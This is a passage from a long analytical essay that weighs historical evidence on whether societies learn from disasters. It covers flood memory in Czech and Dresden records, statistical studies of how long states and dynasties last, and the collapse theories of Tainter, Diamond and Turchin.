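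Another possible explanation is selection. Suppose a valley has five villages on the riverbank and five on a hill, built there to be near a shrine. A flood destroys the lower villages. The hill people's descendants resettle the valley and, following their custom, build on high ground. The next flood does much less damage, although nobody has learned anything about floods. Riris and colleagues write of the resilience of "survivor populations", which is consistent with both selection and learning.

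Frequent shocks may also be smaller. A region that loses 10 per cent of its people in each of its frequent droughts has a resistance of 0.82, while one that loses 40 per cent in a rare and much harsher drought has a resistance of 0.43. The two regions could still be equally vulnerable to droughts of the same severity.

These differences matter because the argument from precedent relies on cumulative effort and learning. Selection raises the average by removing the groups that did badly. It needs many separate groups and enough survivors to replace the ones that failed, so it offers no protection against a threat that reaches everyone at once.

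To distinguish the three processes, researchers would need to measure the hazard separately from the damage, for example by reconstructing rainfall from tree rings. They would also need to show that the same community changed how it built or how it stored food between shocks. Riris and colleagues recorded whether a culture visibly changed during or after each downturn, but their final models did not include this variable, so there is no sign that visible change explained much beyond what frequency explained.

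### One cold period, twenty societies

Comparing societies that went through the same shock at the same time reduces the problem of unequal shocks. In 536 a large volcanic eruption cooled the northern hemisphere, and two more followed by 547. Temperatures fell by one to two degrees Celsius for more than a decade, a period climate historians call the Late Antique Little Ice Age. The anthropologist Peter Peregrine compared 20 societies that experienced it. He chose the period partly because models of a regional nuclear war predict similar cooling.

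Peregrine expected societies to cope better if more of their people took part in politics. Most of these societies left no record of who had a say, so he inferred it from archaeological and historical evidence, such as whether rulers had themselves portrayed as unique figures, how widely they shared authority and how freely people dealt with outsiders. He averaged five such measures into an index of how exclusive the government was. He then scored how much each society changed between roughly the 20 years before 536 and the 20 years after by adding up changes in population, famine and disease, conflict, ritual, village organisation and regional organisation.

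Societies with more exclusive governments tended to change more. The correlation was 0.465, so the index accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in social change. With only 20 societies, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.75, or from almost no relationship to a very strong one. Of the six kinds of change, only conflict had a statistically significant link with exclusive government. When Peregrine allowed for the number of levels of government, that link disappeared, and the links with population, ritual and both kinds of organisation became significant.

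Peregrine's earlier study, *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies* (2018), found a similar result across 33 societies and 22 disasters. It also tested a rival idea from psychology, that societies with strict, well-enforced norms are more resilient. Participation was associated with resilience, but strict norms were not. The later study is not a fully independent confirmation, because it uses the same index and three of the same societies.

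Peregrine's measure of resilience and choice of shock both raise difficulties. A society counts as resilient if it changed little, so one that reformed itself and did well would score poorly. The Byzantine reorganisation of the seventh century would look like a failure to cope. The eruptions also did not create the same hazard everywhere. The University of Arizona's *Positive Societal Response to Past Climate Variability Sets an Example for Today* describes research showing that winters in the eastern Mediterranean were wetter during the cold period, which may have helped farmers in dry areas.

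It is also unclear whether participation helps by promoting learning. Peregrine attributes the benefit to ties between different communities and agencies, which let information and supplies move quickly in an emergency. He adds that these ties seem to help most in rare, large disasters, while close bonds between neighbours help most in small, frequent ones. If he is right, practice with small disasters may leave a society poorly prepared for a big one.

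### When Czech settlers moved uphill

None of these studies shows how long people keep acting on what they learned from a disaster. One way to find out is to study floods, because where people build indicates whether they still take the danger seriously.

*How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examines seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. It compares the heights above the nearest watercourse of 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the 25 years before one of these floods or the 50 years after it. Settlers built higher up in the first 25 years after a flood, but returned to about the old height in the next 25. A larger sample showed no further trend in the third and fourth generations.

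Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses. They call the idea that communities pass down knowledge of distant disasters a "myth", and say that information fades unless something repeats it about once a generation.

The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Fanta and colleagues used the rest of the Czech Republic as a control area, but settlers moved uphill there too, and by more than in the Vltava basin. They argue that most of these floods hit much of central Europe, which is plausible but leaves the study without an unflooded area for comparison. They also checked whether 252 settlements in mapped valleys lay inside the zone that a once-in-a-century flood would cover, and overall the share inside it did not differ significantly before and after the floods. Over the seven centuries, the settlements founded after each flood in the Vltava basin tended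 to be higher than those founded after the previous one. That could be slow learning after all, or later settlers may have moved into hillier country.

Fanta and colleagues also offer another explanation for their main result, which is that people may have remembered the floods but decided that living near water was worth the risk. They needed water every day, while a great flood came once in several generations. In later centuries the population grew, safe land became scarce and industry needed more water. From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, roughly 10 to 15 per cent of new settlements were in flood zones, even after major floods.

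Reminders should help if people live by the river because they have forgotten the danger. But if they accept the risk to be near water, reminders will do little, and people will stay until someone forbids it or supplies water on higher ground.

A case from Indonesia suggests that oral memory can last much longer when a lesson is easy to follow. After a tsunami devastated the island of Simeulue in 1907, survivors passed down a story with the instruction to run to the hills if the sea drew back after a strong earthquake. The islanders did so in December 2004, and Brian McAdoo and colleagues reported in 2006 that only seven of about 78,000 people died. The tradition had lasted 97 years. It required nothing of the islanders until the day of the earthquake, whereas a Czech family that built uphill would have had to carry its water every day.

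### Half-lives in Dresden

*The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters* (Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues, 2019) models how households in Dresden, on the Elbe downstream from the Czech lands, responded to floods between 1798 and 2013. In the model, a damaging flood suddenly raises awareness, the share of households that know they are at risk. Some of these households take precautions, such as buying water barriers or refitting their rooms, and this preparedness reduces the damage from the next flood. Between floods, awareness and preparedness each decline by a fixed percentage every year.

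Barendrecht and colleagues used records of river flow, flood protection, building, damage and survey responses to estimate that awareness halves in about 17 years and preparedness in about 34.5 years. Earlier publications had put the half-life of awareness at 7 to 10 years. A half-life of 17 years would leave about 36 per cent of the original awareness after 25 years and 13 per cent after 50, which is roughly in line with the Czech settlements.

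Dresden had no damaging flood from the 1940s until 2002. By then, according to a model, almost no households were aware of the danger or prepared for it. Awareness and preparedness rose quickly after the 2002 flood. By the next severe flood, in 2013, the average household had taken 39 per cent of the possible precautions. The modelled damage to homes fell from 166 million euros in 2002 to 112 million in 2013, but the 2013 flood was somewhat smaller, so preparedness doesn't explain all of the difference.

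These half-lives are uncertain. The surveys of awareness began only in 2002, and the one after the 2006 flood reached just 21 households. Barendrecht and colleagues constrained their model so that preparedness had to outlast awareness, which makes that finding partly an assumption. When they tested their method on simulated data with observations only from the end of the period, as in the real surveys, it underestimated how quickly people forgot. The true half-life of awareness may therefore be shorter than 17 years.

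Awareness also had almost no effect on how much people built on the flood plain. Homes covered 18 per cent of it in 1798 and 37 per cent in 2014, by the model's estimate. Households were willing to protect their belongings after a flood, but the city kept growing towards the river. This fits the view that people accept some risk in return for a convenient location.

### Why people remembered only one flood

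One of the floods in the Czech study was part of a series across Europe. In *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343*, Kiss, Viglione and colleagues (2026) used more than a thousand entries from chronicles, charters, letters and other sources to identify 16 major floods between late 1341 and 1343. They estimate, from expert judgement, that four of these were of a size expected only once in 500 to 1,000 years. Only the Magdalena Flood of July 1342 survived in public memory, and most modern researchers had also thought it was the only extreme flood of those years.

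Kiss and colleagues think flood marks may explain part of the difference. After the Magdalena Flood, people in German towns put many marks and plaques on the walls of prominent buildings, apparently for the first time. Nobody put up marks in Prague for the Candlemas Flood of February 1342, although it destroyed most of the city's stone bridge.

There are other possible reasons. Many medieval archives have not survived, and chroniclers may have concentrated on one catastrophe and treated the next floods as its continuation. People may also have put up marks partly because they already considered the Magdalena Flood exceptional. A single series of floods is not enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

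The forgotten floods still had lasting effects. After the Candlemas Flood ruined its bridge, Prague built the Charles Bridge, which had higher and wider arches and pointed piers to break up ice, and builders raised the riverbanks by up to nine metres. People in Prague could benefit from these changes for centuries without remembering the flood. Other towns built stone bridges, stronger walls and large dykes. Fanta and colleagues would miss this kind of learning because they looked only at where people founded new settlements.

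The same series of floods also shows a limit to the idea that frequent shocks make societies stronger. In late July 1343 the Jacob Flood struck the Rhine, and a month later the Bartholomew Flood rose two feet higher in Strasbourg, too soon for any town to have redesigned its bridges or walls. Kiss and colleagues warn that governments today often take decades to put flood defences in place, so a similar series could again arrive faster than they can respond.

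### What records and institutions add

Flood marks show later builders exactly how high the water came, which people easily forget. Fanta and colleagues think that Czech settlers often understood that they should build higher, but did not know where the flood zone ended. Officials began to record this systematically only in the twentieth century, with a few earlier exceptions. Even so, a settler who badly wants to live by the river can ignore a flood mark.

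Written accounts have the same weakness. Fanta and colleagues conclude that chronicles and other documents had no effect on how ordinary people behaved. They inferred this from settlement patterns and did not study who had read the documents, but the conclusion is plausible because few medieval villagers could read Latin.

A written rule can protect people better than a chronicle of past disasters, provided that someone enforces it. If the law forbids building below a certain line, an official can stop settlers who have never heard of the last flood, as well as those who know about it but would accept the risk for convenience.

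A standing body, such as a Dutch water board or an Italian plague board, can also repeat the lesson long before the next disaster. The Dresden half-lives give a rough idea of the difference this makes. If a great flood comes once a century and nobody acts in between, less than 2 per cent of the original awareness and about 13 per cent of the preparedness remain when the next one comes. An organisation that inspects defences and reminds residents every year has to restore only about 4 per cent of awareness and 2 per cent of preparedness each time. This assumes that the rates for Dresden's households apply more widely, and that the organisation keeps its funding and motivation.

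Good defences can also make people less careful. Barendrecht and colleagues describe the "levee effect", in which a long period without floods encourages people to build on land protected by dykes. They cite a comparison of Rome and Bangladesh, which found that societies relying on flood protection lose less in an average year but are more prone to a single catastrophic loss. The small floods that used to remind people of the danger no longer happen, and there is more to destroy if the dyke breaks.

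## How long do states last?

If a state keeps what it learns from disasters in its laws, records and offices, its termination risk should fall with age. Termination risk is the chance that a state which has lasted to a given age ends in the next year. A state that has survived two centuries of wars, famines and disputed successions has had far more practice than one founded last year. Historians have dated the beginnings and ends of enough states to test whether termination risk falls with age.

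### What survival analysis measures

Doctors and engineers use survival analysis to study how the risk of death or breakdown changes over time. If 200 states reach the age of 50 and two of them end within the next year, the termination risk at age 50 is 1 per cent. The calculation excludes states that ended before 50.

Biologists distinguish three broad patterns of survival, which *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* applies to civilisations. In Type I, few individuals die young and the risk of death rises later in life, as it does for people in rich countries. In Type II, the risk is the same at every age. In Type III, many die young but the survivors are much safer, as with fish that lay thousands of eggs. If protective learning were the main influence on how long states last, states should follow Type III.

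### Empires with a constant risk

Samuel Arbesman (2011) found in *The Life-Spans of Empires* that the lifespans of 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE fit an exponential distribution, which means that an empire's risk of ending was the same at every age. This early test used dates compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. The mean lifespan was 220 years, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

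If an empire faces a constant risk of ending and the mean life is *m* years, its chance of lasting another *t* years is e^(−t/m). With a mean life of 220 years, the chance for another century is e^(−100/220), or about 63 per cent, whether the empire is 20 years old or 500.

The table compares this with two invented patterns that have nearly the same mean life (216 and 206 years). In the first, the yearly risk rises steadily from 0.1 per cent at founding to 0.7 per cent at age 200, then stays there. In the second, it falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent over the same period, as we would expect if states learned from experience.

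| Age of the state | Chance of another century, constant risk | Rising risk | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just founded | 63% | 78% | 47% |
| 100 years | 63% | 58% | 64% |
| 200 years or more | 63% | 50% | 74% |

If 41 empires faced a constant risk of collapse and had a mean life of 220 years, we should expect two or three to last more than 600 years by luck alone. The long life of an empire such as Byzantium is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of learning, however good its institutions look in hindsight.

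Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and again found a constant risk. The mean life was longer, at 298 years. The median was 210 years, close to the 207 expected if the risk is constant. The data did not depart significantly from the exponential curve (p = 0.71), though, as Ciliberti acknowledges, this doesn't prove that the curve is right. He also set the curve's mean from the same data, which makes a good fit easier to get.

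### Three readings of the Chinese dynasties

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from China's long written record about how long states last. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a study of 22 dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912 CE whose lifespans fitted a power law. In a power law, the chance of lasting at least *t* years is proportional to t^(−a), for some constant *a*. The yearly risk of ending is then a/t, so a dynasty aged 200 faces half the risk of one aged 100.

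Taken literally, this is what we would expect from learning, but the researchers suggested a different explanation, self-organised criticality, in which strain builds up in a system until part of it gives way. In the standard example, a sandpile, each added grain usually causes a small slide and occasionally a huge one. Twenty-two lifespans is also a very small sample for distinguishing a power law from other long-tailed curves.

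Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2012), in *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms*, used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its shape parameter is below 1 if risk falls with age, exactly 1 if risk is constant, and above 1 if it rises. The parameter was 0.999 for 31 Chinese dynasties, which is almost exactly constant risk, and 1.42 for 28 Egyptian dynasties, which is rising risk. Chen and colleagues then merged the two groups, got 1.15, and suggested that dynasties become more likely to end as they age. They justified the merger by showing that the groups did not differ significantly, but with about 30 cases in each, the test could easily miss a real difference. The separate results are therefore more informative than the merged one.

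The best evidence for learning comes from *Bilinear Effect in Complex Systems* (Lam, Bellavia and colleagues, 2010), which ranked 31 Chinese dynasties by lifespan. Plotted by rank, the lifespans fell along two straight lines that met at about 57 years. Consecutive lifespans were 3.6 years apart on average below that age and 22.2 years apart above it. Lam and colleagues concluded that a dynasty that survives past 57 years becomes more stable, through "adaptive learning, restructuring, or other means".

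By my calculation, their lines imply that the yearly risk rises from about 0.9 per cent at founding to 1.8 per cent just before age 57, drops to 0.3 per cent, and then rises again to about 0.7 per cent by age 250. Steady learning does not fit this pattern well, since it is hard to see why states would learn all at once at age 57. Lam and colleagues also reproduced the two lines with a model that includes no learning, in which provinces and a central government pass revenue to each other until the centre runs out.

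Selection could also explain the drop. Five of the dynasties on Chen and colleagues' list followed one another in the tenth century, when China was divided, and none lasted longer than 16 years. Once weak dynasties like these have gone, the average risk among those left is lower, even though no single dynasty has become safer. Even a clear fall in risk with age would therefore not be enough to show learning.

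### A risk that rises for two centuries

The most thorough study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), found that the termination risk of premodern states rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then stayed roughly constant at the higher level. This is the opposite of what we would expect if states learned from experience. The pattern held in both collections the study used, which Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes as 324 states from Kemp's MOROS dataset, dating from between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and 291 polities from Seshat, the databank behind CrisisDB.

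This differs from human ageing. According to a summary from Washington State University, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. For states the risk stops rising, and a few have lasted for millennia. The pattern was similar in Europe, the early Americas and China, according to the same summary, although Chinese dynasties seem to have had an upper limit of around 300 years.

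Scheffer and colleagues suggest several mechanisms that could weaken a state over a couple of centuries. Its people may exhaust soils and forests, and its administration may become more complex and costly, which is Tainter's theory. Wealth may concentrate in fewer hands, and institutions may become more extractive, letting a ruling group take more from everyone else. Kemp has also mentioned conflict within the elite and disease in crowded cities. These remain hypotheses, because the study measured only how long states lasted, not soil, inequality or other conditions inside them.

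On this view, an invasion or drought may end an old state that would have survived the same shock when it was young. *The vulnerability of aging states* therefore treats such events as proximate causes and recommends that researchers also study what determines a state's resilience to them.

Scheffer and colleagues describe their results as initial insights. Scheffer told the University of Exeter that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the same mechanisms. That is a reasonable warning, but the study doesn't test it, because it covers only premodern states.

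Two problems also make the rise itself uncertain. Kemp used Seshat as one of his sources for MOROS, so the agreement between the two collections is not independent confirmation. The more serious problem is survivorship bias. A state that fell after 15 years is less likely to have left inscriptions or coins than one that lasted 150. If many short-lived states are missing, the measured risk for young states will be too low, and risk will seem to rise with age even if it doesn't.

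The conflict with Ciliberti's result looks real. A rise in risk as steep as the invented one in the table would put the share of survivors about 15 percentage points above the constant-risk curve at around age 100, and a test on 168 empires should normally detect a gap that size. A gentler rise could go undetected. The lists also differ in what they include. Ciliberti's covers only empires, and it counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty separately.

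### How MOROS was built

Kemp and a research assistant, Oscar Rousham, started from Seshat, the Correlates of War project's list of states since 1815, Taagepera's surveys, and a four-volume encyclopedia of empires. They removed duplicates, checked most entries against other literature, and added 22 states, mainly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. The full dataset covers more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021.

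Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and extract resources from them by coercion. To qualify, a state had to rule beyond a single city and have institutions that worked without relying on the ruler's charisma. The second condition is sensible as a definition, but it could exclude states that fell apart when their founders died, which would add to the shortage of short-lived cases.

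He left out 30 polities because experts disagreed about their dates by decades, or because it was unclear whether they were states at all. The excluded polities include the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation, Elam and Venice. Elam, at about 2,000 years, and Venice, at just over 1,000, are among the five longest-lived cases on Ciliberti's list. Few states reach such ages, so leaving out even a handful could make old states look more fragile than they were.

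Kemp used the dates that most historians accept and recorded a lowest and a highest estimate where they disagree. There is no numerical threshold for when a state has ended. For instance, the collapse of the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean is listed under 1177 BCE, although it took decades.

The end dates also mark very different events. Some mark the breakdown of a whole political and economic order, while others mark Rome's change from republic to empire or a coup that put a new family on the Chinese throne. Specialists in different fields use different conventions for when one state becomes another, and many never state them. These conventions greatly affect the averages. The 31 Chinese dynasties on Chen and colleagues' list lasted 98 years on average, less than half the mean for Arbesman's empires, partly because the list counts a new ruling family as a new state.

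CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, offers a stricter version of the dataset, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. The dataset also has a subset of 59 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres. CSER advises researchers to run their analysis on every version and warns them not to treat the entries as collapses. Classifying each ending by type would be better, and Kemp plans to do this. Until then, it remains possible that coups become more common as a state ages while true collapses do not.

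### Can states learn and still become more fragile?

States may have learned to handle some threats even if their overall risk rose, because inequality or soil exhaustion may have made other threats worse. The data show only the net effect of these changes.

Research on businesses suggests another way that learning and fragility could go together. *The mortality of companies* describes the liability of obsolescence, a theory that firms get better at their work as they age by adapting closely to their surroundings, but that this specialisation leaves them more exposed to new kinds of shock when the surroundings change. A state could have the same problem if its frontier forts and tax rolls were suited to the enemies of a century ago. Experience would then protect it mainly against familiar threats, which would weaken the argument from precedent when applied to new technologies.

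A successor state can also keep what an earlier state learned. The Sui dynasty, which reunited China in the late sixth century, lasted 37 years. The Tang dynasty replaced it, kept much of its law and administration, and ruled for 289 years. In the data, these appear as an early failure and an unrelated long success. To detect this kind of learning, we would have to check whether successor states outlasted the states they replaced, which a comparison of ages within each state can't show.

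### Warning signs in Pueblo villages

If societies do become more fragile with age, signs of it should appear before they break down. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) looks for such signs among the maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States. They lived in villages and had no states of the kind in MOROS, but they left an unusually precise record. Tree rings in their building timbers show the year people felled each tree, so Scheffer and colleagues could count construction year by year for about eight centuries.

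They relied on critical slowing down, the general tendency of systems near a tipping point to recover more slowly from disturbances. Slower recovery raises autocorrelation, meaning that each year's deviation from the trend is more like the previous year's. Suppose a drought cuts building to 40 per cent below normal. With an autocorrelation of 0.2, building would be only 8 per cent below normal a year later. With 0.8, it would still be 32 per cent below, and about 20 per cent below after three years.

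Between roughly 500 and 1300 CE, Pueblo societies went through five transformations, in which people largely stopped building and then changed where they lived, how they built and what pottery they made. Autocorrelation and the size of the fluctuations both rose before four of the five. Scheffer and colleagues compared the autocorrelation trends with randomised versions of the same data and found that the combined probability of getting them by chance was 0.0038. Poor harvests explain some of these four transformations better than others. The first two came in bad years for maize, but people had earlier got through worse years without a transformation. In the third, building declined before the drought of the mid-1100s began. The fourth, around 1217, coincided with unusually poor growing conditions. Other evidence shows that violence increased towards the end of several of the periods.

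The fifth transformation was the most severe. In the late thirteenth century the whole remaining farming population left the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. The indicators moved erratically beforehand, possibly because the series was short, but Scheffer and colleagues think it more likely that outside causes drove people away, including a strong climatic downturn and pressure from other groups.

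Scheffer and colleagues admit that tree-felling is an indirect measure of how people felt about their society. They also picked the start of each decline by eye and then looked at the decades before it. This method shows how often a warning came before a transformation, but not how often the same signal appeared and nothing happened. People at the time would have needed to know both to judge how seriously to take the signal. Ciliberti's work on the size of empires gives even less reason to expect a warning, since empires that lasted under three centuries typically stayed at their greatest extent until they ended.

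### Does size protect a population?

Even if a state can't count on learning, growth might make it safer. In a large population, one family's bad year should cancel out another's good one. If people's fortunes were independent, the volatility of population growth (its standard deviation from year to year) would fall with the square root of population size, so a population 16 times larger would have a quarter of the volatility.

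Hamilton and Walker (2025), in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, tested this on 228 indigenous populations in Brazil, with census estimates from 1749 to 2023. Volatility fell only with the fourth root of size, so a population 16 times larger was just twice as steady. Hamilton and Walker explain this by demographic synchrony, the tendency of people in the same community to do well or badly together. If any two people's outcomes have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the growth rate in a population of *N* is

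(s² / N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where *s*² is the variance for one person. With *ρ* at zero, the second factor is 1 and size gives its full protection. Any positive correlation weakens that protection. By their estimate, a community of 400 fluctuates as if it had only about 20 independent members.

They see a paradox in this because people share food and childcare to protect one another from individual bad luck, but sharing also makes them depend on one another, which leaves the whole group more exposed to a common shock. The explanation is plausible, though the census data do not separate the effects of cooperation from those of an epidemic that strikes everyone at once.

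Hamilton and Walker's data give little support to their further suggestion that synchrony helps explain why large empires collapsed. The median census in their data counted 414 people, and their fitted curve implies a volatility of roughly 9 per cent a year for a group of about that size. Extended to a million people, the curve gives about 1.2 per cent, which is far too small for random fluctuation to be a likely cause of an empire's end. They also define collapse as a loss of population viability, whereas most of the terminations in MOROS left plenty of people alive under a new government.

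### Why these figures give no extinction rate

The evidence is mixed on how a state's risk of ending changes with age. Two lists of empires fit a constant risk, while the largest collections of states fit a rising one. The one clear drop with age can be explained without learning. If states steadily learned to protect themselves, there should be a widespread fall in risk as they age, and nobody has found one.

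It would be a mistake to estimate humanity's risk of extinction from these figures, for example by treating the 37 per cent chance that one of Arbesman's empires ends within a century as the chance that humanity goes extinct in that time. State termination is only the second rung on the ladder of severity. People outlived every one of the hundreds of states that ended in these datasets, so the data include no extinctions from which to estimate that risk.

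The chance that all states will fall together depends on how closely their fates are connected, which we can't work out from the lifespans of individual states. In a world of 50 states, each with a 37 per cent chance of ending in the next century, the chance that all 50 would end is less than one in a billion trillion if their fates are independent, and 37 per cent if they always fall together. The real world lies somewhere between these extremes. Even if every state ended, humanity could survive, since people lived without states for most of the species' history.

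## Why do societies that solve problems still collapse?

The lifespans of states suggest that experience does not make them much safer, but don't explain why. Historians have proposed many explanations. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* reports that by 1984 Alexander Demandt had listed about 210 theories for the fall of Rome alone.

Many theories blame collapse on a single event or condition, such as a drought, an invasion or class conflict. Roman's objection to blaming a single shock also applies to internal troubles. Class conflict and bad management exist in every period of a society's history, so they can't by themselves explain why it broke down in a particular century. Shortages alone don't explain it either, because societies often developed their administrations partly to deal with them. We therefore need to know what had changed by the time of the final shock.

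This objection works only if the shocks were similar. A society that survived nine droughts could fall to a tenth that lasted twice as long, even if it had not become weaker. The Aztecs and Incas had never been exposed to smallpox before the sixteenth century. But when the last shock looks ordinary, it makes sense to look for a weakness inside the society. Joseph Tainter, Jared Diamond, Peter Turchin and Luke Kemp each propose a different weakness.

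### Tainter and the cost of solving problems

Tainter sees societies as organisations for solving problems. When a problem comes up, people add officials, soldiers, specialists, rules or irrigation works, which he calls adding complexity. This usually works, but the additions need resources every year. Tainter (2006) explains in *Social complexity and sustainability* that people first choose solutions that are effective and need few resources. Later solutions take more resources and achieve less, and eventually a new layer of organisation uses more than it brings in.

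The numbers below are invented, and we can think of them as tonnes of grain a year.

| Layer added | Benefit it adds | What it costs | Net return on this layer | Total yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | +30 | 30 |
| Second | 30 | 12 | +18 | 48 |
| Third | 20 | 15 | +5 | 53 |
| Fourth | 10 | 19 | −9 | 44 |
| Fifth | 3 | 24 | −21 | 23 |

Suppose a society loses 40 tonnes to a bad harvest. With three layers, it can cover the loss and have 13 tonnes left, but with five it is 17 tonnes short. The harvest is equally bad in both cases, so the answer to Roman's question about what had changed is the number of layers.

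Suppose raiders have started taking 15 tonnes a year, and the fourth layer is an army that stops them. The society's surplus would fall from 53 tonnes to 38 without the army, but only to 44 with it. Adding the army is therefore the right choice, even though the society has a smaller surplus than before the raiders came.

Tainter's best evidence for falling returns comes from farming and research. In northern Greece, an extra hour of work produced about 15 times as much on land worked for 200 hours a year as on land worked for 2,000. American dairy farmers raised the milk yield per cow by 50 per cent between 1850 and 1910, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent, so each cow took about 80 per cent more work. Roman adds that in 1958 the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers as in 1946 to produce the same number of patent applications. Falling returns to government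 are harder to show, because nobody has a good measure of what a layer of officials is worth.

Tainter's leading case is the Western Roman Empire. Rome's early conquests were so profitable that in 167 BCE the Republic stopped collecting its direct tax from citizens. But Rome also had to govern each new province and guard its frontier. By the second century CE, Rome had few rich neighbours left that it could defeat, so emperors had to meet these costs mainly from taxes on each year's harvest.

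Such taxes left little in reserve for a war, and emperors often covered the gap by putting less silver in the coinage. The denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus and about half silver by the early third century. By around 270, the main silver coin contained less than 5 per cent. Halving the silver in each coin let an emperor pay twice as many soldiers from the same metal, until prices caught up. *The Collapse of The Roman Empire* (2008), an extract from one of Tainter's essays, describes how third-century emperors doubled the army, issued masses of worthless coins and commandeered supplies. Diocletian, who took power in 284, divided the provinces into smaller ones, appointed more officials, and introduced a census so he could tax land and people more thoroughly. On Tainter's account, these measures saved the empire for a time but used up the reserves it would need later, and the last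 western emperor lost his throne in 476.

Tainter's theory is the most direct challenge to the argument from precedent. If it is right, Rome's recovery under Diocletian made Rome less able to handle the next crisis, whereas a defender of the argument would count that recovery as evidence that Rome could handle it.

There are two serious objections to Tainter's account of Rome. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, by Ugo Bardi and colleagues, points out that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. Emperors may have debased the coinage partly because silver was running out. Tainter's later work treats mining as another case of diminishing returns, since miners take the easiest ore first. That is reasonable, but it changes the explanation, because a mine can run out whatever the size of the government.

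The other objection is that the eastern half of the empire survived with much the same taxes, army and officials. The historian Peter Heather adds in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) that much of the countryside was prosperous in the fourth century, which would be unlikely if taxes were ruinous. He gives more weight to the Huns, who drove other peoples across the frontier, and to the Vandals' capture of Carthage in 439, which deprived the West of its richest source of revenue. A defender of Tainter could reply that farms can prosper while the state has no reserves, and that a state with reserves might have survived the loss of one region, but this doesn't explain why the East did better.

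Tainter recognises two alternatives to collapse. A society can simplify itself, as Byzantium did in the seventh century, or it can find enough new energy to sustain growing complexity, as industrial societies have done with fossil fuels. A society that relies on new energy can continue for as long as it keeps finding more.

### Diamond and the failure to respond

In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond compares societies using five factors: environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of friendly trading partners, and the society's response to its environmental problems. The first four may not matter in a given case, but he considers the fifth always important. People damage the soil or forests they depend on, which leaves them less able to cope with a cold period, an enemy or a break in trade. Their survival then depends on whether they change how they live.

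All five factors appear in Diamond's account of the Norse in Greenland, who arrived from Iceland around 985 and had disappeared by about 1450. They cut turf and scarce trees, and their livestock wore away the thin soil. The climate cooled, they sometimes fought with the Inuit, and fewer ships came from Norway. Diamond argues that they might have survived if they had learned from the Inuit, who hunted ringed seals through the ice in winter. Instead, they kept raising cattle and building European-style churches.

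Archaeologists have since questioned how stubborn the Norse were. Chemical traces in their bones show that they ate more and more food from the sea, mostly seals. Andrew Dugmore and colleagues argued in 2012 that the Norse had adapted well for centuries by organising large communal hunts, but that this made them depend on a few activities that needed many people. When the climate and trade worsened together, they could not easily adapt again. Diamond knew that the Norse ate more seal, but criticised them for never adopting the Inuit's winter methods. Even so, if Dugmore and colleagues are right, the Norse's trouble came partly from an earlier success, which is closer to Tainter's view than to Diamond's.

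A more general worry is circularity. If we call a response inadequate only because the society later collapsed, the fifth factor explains nothing. Roman asks what stopped these societies from finding a better solution. Diamond answers that people may fail to foresee a problem, or fail to notice it because it grows slowly. They may also notice it and do nothing because some of them profit from it, or try to solve it and fail. These distinctions are useful, but to test them we would need to judge a response before we know the outcome.

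*Population Collapse in Elite-Dominated Societies* (Akhavan and Yorke, 2019) mentions the Pacific island of Tikopia, whose people kept their numbers steady and used their resources sustainably. Diamond contrasts it with Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, although archaeologists now dispute whether a collapse happened there. But a 2004 study of 69 Pacific islands by Barry Rolett and Diamond found that differences in rainfall, temperature, soil and other natural conditions explained much of the variation in deforestation. Some islanders may have made choices no worse than their neighbours' but lived on more fragile islands.

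### Turchin and too many aspiring leaders

Turchin's structural-demographic theory is about revolts and civil wars more than the loss of a whole way of life. It builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov applied it to several agrarian states in *Secular Cycles* (2009).

The process begins when peace lets the population grow faster than the supply of land and work, so wages fall and rents rise. This hurts most people, but landowners and employers grow richer and more numerous. More families then want high office for their sons, while the number of posts grows slowly or not at all. Some of the disappointed become leaders of the discontented poor. Meanwhile the state has to spend more on its army and on jobs for the elite, but the elite resist the taxes needed to fund this. Once the state can't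 pay its soldiers, it can't suppress a revolt. War and disease then reduce the population and the elite until wages recover and the cycle can start again. In agrarian societies, a full cycle takes roughly two or three centuries.

Turchin combines the three pressures in an index of political stress:

stress = mass discontent × elite competition × state financial distress

Because he multiplies discontent, competition and financial distress, they have a large effect when they rise together. If all three go up by half, stress rises to about 3.4 times its earlier level. If discontent and competition both double but financial distress falls to a quarter, stress doesn't change. On this theory, a solvent state can survive a great deal of discontent. But multiplying the three is a choice, and a different formula could rank the same crises differently.

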